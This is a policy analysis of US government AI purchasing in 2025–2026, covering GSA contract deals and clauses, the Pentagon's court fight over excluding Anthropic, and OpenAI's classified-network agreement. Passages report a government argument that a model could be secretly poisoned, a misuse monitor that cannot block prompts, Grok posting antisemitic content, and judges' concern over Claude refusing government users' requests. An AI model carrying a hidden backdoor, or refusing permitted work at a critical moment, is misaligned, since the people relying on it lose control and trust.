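Agencies are in a better position than this arithmetic suggests if they can switch suppliers easily. GSA lists Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity, and an agency can hold several subscriptions at once for very little. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum spend, so an agency can stop using either product at any time. The models are close substitutes for ordinary office work, such as summarizing a report. Developers also keep cutting the price of a given level of performance, and a company that raised its government prices while its rivals cut theirs would lose business.

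The terms may help as well. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agreement includes most-favored pricing, a one-year review, and a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings. A buyer who knows how much each agency uses can bargain harder in 2028. GSA officials were thinking about dependence in 2025, too. They said they wanted to lengthen the short deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure," as MeriTalk quoted them. (OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer, so they apparently meant one maker's products gradually spreading through an agency's systems.)

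Another defense is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July 2026 letter that such models protect users from being locked in to one provider. Nvidia would gain if more people used these models, since it sells the chips to run them, but the argument is sound because a supplier cannot raise the price of a model that an agency already has on its own servers. The agency must pay for the servers, however.

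Competition protects agencies best while they use the models only for chat, and less once they have connected a model to their records and built software around it. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude. An office chatbot is far easier to replace than a classified system, and AI agents that process a benefits agency's case files fall somewhere in between. The discounts also apply to list prices, which the developers set, so an increase in the list price would reduce the value of a 50% discount.

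### The White House rules

GSA presented the OneGov deals as support for two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which a model's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Relying on Claude to reject disability claims would count as high-impact, but asking it to shorten an email would not. Agencies must test a high-impact system in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, though they can grant themselves waivers.

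M-25-22, which covers AI purchases, directs agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, to guard against lock-in, and to favor American products. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems. Both give instructions to agencies, so their protections bind a developer only if an agency writes them into a contract.

In July 2025 President Trump added a political requirement. His order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, OMB issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into contracts and collect basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable use policy.

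There is no agreed test for whether a model is neutral. A model's answer about abortion or immigration varies with how the question is worded, and two officials could disagree about whether the same answer is partisan. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

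### GSA's contract clause

On March 6, 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers would have to insert in every contract for AI capabilities. The draft would have secured the government's right to use the systems for lawful government purposes. It also set rules on data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) reported that the clause covered AI that a contractor used internally while doing other work for the government. GSA gave the public two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline after industry protested.

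A revised draft in June made substantial concessions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets, a limit on what a company would owe if the government dropped its product, and a chance to fix problems before termination. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license for the government but still found parts of the draft unworkable (PSC, 2026).

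More than 75 comments arrived over the summer, many about who should be responsible for a model's behavior. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, argued that it could not be responsible for systems it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, which it said GSA had no authority to make. Nvidia, by contrast, worried that the rule would impose duties on publishers of open models who never see government data. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) describes both positions. A coalition of vendors added that contractors could not guarantee a neutral model or prevent commercial providers from having people review content. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other civil-society groups listed the "unbiased AI" requirements among their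 key concerns.

GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking process. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, through which agencies buy the OneGov products. Contracting officers may choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA still has to hold a formal rulemaking with another round of comments, and has set no dates for it.

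The final clause applies only when the government itself is buying AI. Its main provisions, as described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), are these:

- The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.
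- The government may run automated tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content," and may suspend use at any time.
- The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful.
- The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
- The clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service.

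Most of the "unbiased AI" language is gone, a change Tillipman welcomed. Contractors must still supply documentation on the principles if asked. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose models give answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks there is still some room for political pressure, but much less than in the earlier drafts.

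The clause does make suppliers more accountable to civilian agencies. An agency can find out that its supplier has weakened a model's safeguards, and it can act on that without waiting for the contract to expire. But these provisions don't stop the agency itself from misusing the model, which is still governed by the law, the OMB memoranda and whatever use restrictions the developer can still enforce. The override makes those restrictions less certain, because a right that the clause grants the government would take precedence over a developer's ban on some lawful use if the two conflicted.

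The data rules create a similar difficulty. The clause lets service providers see government data "only to the extent necessary" to do the work. This keeps tax records and draft regulations from people who don't need to read them, but a developer that sees less of what officials ask will also find it harder to notice abuse.

### Buying Grok

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, including praise of Hitler. xAI blamed the public chatbot's instructions, not the underlying model. The company's deal with GSA came two months later. FedScoop reported that the deal had been delayed following controversies at xAI.

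Advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked OMB in August 2025 to keep Grok out of the government. They argued that a model with this record failed the administration's own standards of truthfulness and neutrality. They asked again in early 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. The images were a different kind of failure and came half a year after the July posts, which made it harder to treat those posts as an isolated mistake.

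GSA's public case for the purchase was mostly about access, and its September 2025 announcement did not mention the posts (GSA 2025). Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said widespread access to advanced models was essential to efficient government and to winning "the global AI race," and GSA promised "secure access." xAI agreed to provide engineers to help agencies install the models.

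GSA's position has some merit, because another supplier gives agencies more bargaining power, no agency has to order Grok, and a civil servant who uses it to summarize a regulation is unlikely to see anything like the posts on X. But the same argument would apply equally to any capable model, so it does not address the complaint that this one had failed in public. A listing on a government-wide price list also suggests to a busy official that somebody has already checked the product.

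The new clause allows, but does not require, officials to test Grok for the kind of content that appeared in July 2025, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A model that praised Hitler unprompted would surely fail such a test. In late November 2026, GSA was still offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents.

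## Anthropic's use restrictions and its exclusion by the Pentagon

GSA settled most of its differences with AI suppliers through drafts and comment letters, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went to court. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal. By the time the second court ruled in late September, the military had moved nearly all its classified work to other companies' models.

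### Claude on military networks

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the parties disputed few of the facts it sets out. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. The $200 million prototype agreement followed in July 2025.

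Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its rules for the public. They allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and both prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon granted the clearances and signed its agreement with Anthropic.

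Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its use restrictions on Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only has a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to sift through Americans' phone records and the model had complied, Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out.

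### The talks

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for everyday use of AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but the last two restrictions. For three months from December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

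Amodei defended the restriction on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that the law was out of date, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. For instance, an agency may be able to buy location records from phone apps without a warrant. Analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, but a model could match the records of millions with social media posts and write a profile of each person, without any change in the law. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

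The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how it used Claude. In a January 9, 2026, memorandum with a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

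Both sides also argued their case publicly. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies, and he gave the New York Times an interview in February. News stories quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the publicity.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which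 lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be calling Claude both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

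### February 27 and the following week

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. He called the company "radical left" and "woke" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition.

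A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power. They said he could not have meant the ban literally, but he never withdrew it, and they refused to agree to a court order against it.

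Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA took Claude off USAi, its testing platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department officials told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal designations were much narrower than the posts. Hegseth signed them on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. They covered what the Pentagon buys, directly or through contractors, and did not stop a company that sells boots to the military from using Claude in its own office.

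On March 2, in the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." The talks still continued, and on the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, and the differences between them explain much of what happened in court.

Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010. It was worried that a globalized electronics industry would expose the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or undermine it in some other way. Such systems include those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. To exclude a supplier, the Pentagon has to take these steps:

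1. Senior acquisition and technology officials jointly recommend the exclusion, on the basis of a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. The Secretary consults procurement officials, then determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. The Secretary notifies committees of Congress and explains which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work.

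The Secretary may then bar the company from supplying those systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. The statute doesn't require the Pentagon to hear from the company first, probably because Congress was thinking of foreign spies. The law gives the Secretary no power over other agencies, or over contractors whose work has nothing to do with those systems.

The newer law is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency and covers information technology more broadly. It also defines the risk more broadly, as a threat from "any person" who might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate how it works.

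Under section 4713's normal procedure, the agency's chief acquisition and information officers make a joint recommendation, and the agency notifies the company, which has 30 days to object. The agency head can then exclude the company only after determining in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and after notifying Congress. If national security is urgently at stake, however, the agency head can act first and deal with notice and objections later. The Pentagon used this exception. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead chose a law that agencies rarely use.

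Challenges to actions under the two laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation, the two posts and the agencies' actions in an ordinary trial court. It filed a case in each court on March 9.

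| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Hearing the company | The statute requires none in advance | 30 days to object, or a later chance in urgent cases |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026 | Panel upheld the exclusion 2 to 1 on September 25, 2026 |

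### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on March 26. The injunction helps explain how Anthropic kept its civilian customers. She ruled for the company on nearly every claim in her final decision on August 27.

She held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, because section 3252 is about covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking hard questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

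Anthropic had also rebutted the technical case against it. In the four-page memorandum that was the government's entire rationale, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it could not, and the government did not contest it. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it. To update Claude, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17 but dropped it from another a week later.

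The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned." This is possible in principle, because nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave from its billions of internal numbers, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But a dishonest employee at any AI company could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

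Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's letters to Congress were identical and did not discuss less intrusive measures. The memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, but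 the Pentagon raised concerns about supply chain risk only once the dispute was in the news. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, since the matter was not too urgent to wait. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for the agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means, as she did not order it to buy or keep Claude.

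### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the full docket, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that they agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm.

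At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the military would soon need a newer model and that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today." Anthropic's evidence about deployed models did not resolve this concern. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

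On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas in the majority, and Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

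Lin had looked at what appear to be some of the same incidents and gave them little weight. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation, but nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system, but better evidence that a model might refuse at a bad moment or that a supplier might start a dispute over its terms during a war.

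On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for favoring more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

According to Clearinghouse, Henderson argued in her written dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not," given that she dissented and given her comments in May.

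### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different decisions under different laws, so the government can obey both. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the president's government-wide ban, from Hegseth's threat to contractors and from the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of the work contractors do for them. A defense contractor can therefore use Claude for its payroll but can't build it into a product for the Air Force. In practice, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more to the Pentagon. Michael had predicted this two weeks earlier, when he called that case "the more important one" and accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California.

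Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. Lin had to consider whether Anthropic was an adversary, but the D.C. Circuit did not, because section 4713 covers "any person." That 2018 law also expressly allows the Pentagon, in an emergency, to act first and hear objections later. The Pentagon later reconsidered its decision and told Anthropic the result in early June.

But the courts also disagree about why the government acted, which a difference in wording can't explain. Anthropic's February 26 statement both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the Pentagon, so the timing fits either explanation. Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access," which he made privately before making it in public, supports the majority's view. Lin can cite the memorandum, which listed press statements as part of the risk. Her argument is stronger, since an official who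 cared only about the contract term would have had no reason to mention the press. It is strongest against the two posts, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision, for which the refusal alone might have been enough reason.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key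 parts of its ruling when Congress had explained in its own words which threats it meant.

The petition was still pending in mid-November. Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the D.C. Circuit probably will rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The day after Lin's final decision, Whitford (2026) noted in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that further appeals were possible.

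### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems and networks within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

The Pentagon missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The work in Palantir's Maven system, which the military had used in the bombing of Iran, had moved months earlier.

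To replace a model, the military has to test the new one's security and then check how it performs on realistic tasks. Users also have to rewrite instructions they had tailored to the old model, and check that the new model's summaries and lists of possible targets are at least as accurate. The Pentagon now uses several models. Michael admitted that it had been wrong to rely on one, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind.

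Officials have been inconsistent about how much the military needed Claude and how dangerous it was. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then three days later declared the company a risk but required it to keep supplying the military for up to six months. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with especially strong cybersecurity skills. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos. Officials would be unlikely to allow that if they truly feared sabotage by Anthropic.

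Accounts also conflict on what happened to Anthropic's existing contracts. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled them after the designation. In California, however, the government's lawyers argued that the company had suffered no lasting harm, partly because its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. They may have meant its contracts with civilian agencies.

Michael said that the transition had "been great," that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, and he gave no measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is better evidence of the limits of GenAI.mil, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to email, than of which company's model is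 best.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

Neither court denied that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms or that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. A harder question is whether a supplier that wants the military's business should be able to forbid lawful uses.

The Pentagon's main argument is that democratically accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, who chooses the Secretary of Defense, and both answer to Congress and the courts, while Amodei is unelected. As the D.C. Circuit's majority put it, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. There is also a practical argument. If five suppliers each forbade a different set of lawful operations, an officer planning a mission would have to check five contracts, and a company could change its list whenever its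 leadership changed.

The Pentagon's other argument is about reliability. Michael says that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction. But a ship under attack by dozens of drones might need software to choose targets faster than its crew could, and the captain would have no time to call. Early in the dispute, Lawfare acknowledged some real concerns about vendor reliability with Claude but criticized Hegseth's response.

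Anthropic replied in court that its restrictions were only contract terms and could not switch anything off. That refutes the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely, but it doesn't fully answer the Pentagon. An officer who takes contracts seriously will obey the restrictions even if no software enforces them, and Anthropic wants this, because the restrictions are meant to limit what the military does.

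Anthropic's case for its restrictions is easier to make for weapons than for surveillance. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do. A company that publishes a maximum load for its helicopter isn't claiming authority over military operations, and an AI developer knows more than a general about how its model fails. If Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, the Pentagon should want to know. This argument would also stop applying once Anthropic's models were good enough, and the company could then lift the restriction.

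The surveillance restriction is a political judgment. Claude might be very good at compiling profiles of Americans, and Anthropic would worry more as models improved. Ideally, Congress would decide how the government may use purchased data and a model that can read all of it. The Pentagon can fairly object that a company shouldn't write surveillance policy because it finds the legislature too slow. But Anthropic never tried to stop the government from conducting surveillance with other tools. It refused to supply one tool, and a supplier's freedom to set terms would mean little if it could set them only on engineering grounds.

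The Pentagon's two arguments are good reasons to buy a different model, but they don't justify treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Hegseth said in February that he had plenty of other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon told Lin that it needed the designation to keep Claude out of subcontractors' work as well. That aim is reasonable, but Michael's memorandum never mentioned it, and ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

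The restrictions protected the public less than either side implied. The military kept the same powers under the same laws and moved its work to suppliers that had agreed to other terms, including OpenAI, which negotiated limits of its own. One company's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon for about seven months. The disruption would have been far greater if every capable supplier had refused, but the exclusion makes that less likely. A developer that now wants to forbid some lawful use knows that it could lose both the Pentagon and defense contractors as customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost billions of dollars in a single year.

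## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On the evening of February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced he was excluding Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had secured both limits Anthropic had insisted on, and a third limit of its own. But it also accepted the term Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes."

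The clauses OpenAI has published mostly repeat limits already set by law or Pentagon policy. OpenAI's technical control over its models could restrict the military more than these clauses do, but outsiders can't tell how much because neither side has released the terms that govern that control.

### The published clauses

In a statement the next day, OpenAI named three "red lines" and quoted two paragraphs of the contract. The red lines are unconditional prohibitions, but each matching clause depends on rules outside the contract.

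| OpenAI's red line | What the clause forbids | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" surveillance law | Monitoring under some constraint, and data that isn't private, such as records on sale |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Any weapon for which no rule requires human control |
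| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Any decision that no such rule reserves for a person |

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), and does not ban autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon built a drone that chooses its own targets, tested it thoroughly and approved it under the directive, the published clause would allow an OpenAI model to direct that drone unless another rule required human control. In his announcement, Altman promised "human responsibility for the use of force," which is similarly loose because an officer can be responsible for a strike that a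 machine chose.

The contract also ties the Pentagon's use to "well-established safety and oversight protocols," but Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, think this adds little restriction, because no such protocols exist yet and the military could probably write them itself. They quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called everything after "all lawful use" "not really operative except as window dressing." A State Department official also wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use," according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

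### What citing the law adds

A clause that only cites the law is still useful to OpenAI. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that repeating a legal duty in a contract may not change the duty but can change the remedies. For example, if an analyst unlawfully used an OpenAI model to search Americans' private messages, OpenAI generally couldn't sue under the Fourth Amendment on their behalf, but it could complain that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

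That helps only when the use is already illegal. Anthropic had wanted to rule out two kinds of use even where the government considered them lawful, which OpenAI's first published text does not do.

The Pentagon also decides first what is lawful. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, considers this the main difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. Anthropic would have kept the power to enforce its own prohibitions, while OpenAI's limits refer to legal authorities that the government interprets. If OpenAI's lawyers and the Pentagon's disagreed about whether a surveillance program was legal, the program could run for months or years before anyone resolved the dispute.

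OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* concludes from the Anthropic talks that the government must think some mass surveillance is lawful if a ban on it conflicted with "any lawful purpose." The two sides may mean different things by "surveillance." An official who doesn't count analyzing purchased location records as surveillance can sincerely say that mass surveillance is illegal and still want to analyze those records.

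The existing law is also weaker than OpenAI's statement suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that several readers who studied the relevant national security law found wide loopholes in the rules on both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can change many of these rules by itself.

### If the law or policy changes

OpenAI said it had dealt with that last problem. According to its statement, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today," so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if they were later loosened. When a user on X asked about the phrase "applicable law," Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed."

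Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording doesn't achieve this. They cite Supreme Court cases in which a later law overrode an earlier bargain. In one, a railroad gave a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle a claim for injuries, but they lost the passes after Congress banned free passes in 1906. In another, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The contracts required the institutions to comply with "all applicable statutes," and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision to mean that this included statutes Congress had not yet passed.

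These cases prove less than Howard and Versweyveld think. The couple lost because Congress had forbidden what their contract required, whereas OpenAI worries that Congress or the Pentagon will permit what its contract forbids. The Pentagon can keep a promise to be stricter than the law without limiting Congress's power, and it makes such a promise whenever it accepts a use restriction. Tillipman also thinks the right wording could hold the Pentagon to today's standards.

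Howard and Versweyveld's argument about the drafting is much stronger. Lawyers can fix the law as of a certain date with a "freezing clause," which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence that describes what the directive requires. It cites the surveillance laws only by their ordinary names, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress has amended many times. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that the dated citation might freeze the weapons directive but doesn't consider the directive much of a practical barrier anyway.

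A court would look first at what the two sides wrote, so Mulligan's explanation doesn't settle the matter. If the unpublished part of the contract contains a freezing clause, it is hard to see why OpenAI didn't quote it when lawyers challenged this point.

### The March amendments

The deal was unpopular, including among OpenAI's own staff. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to first place in the App Store, according to Tillipman. Altman conceded that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy." According to thezvi, OpenAI started negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday.

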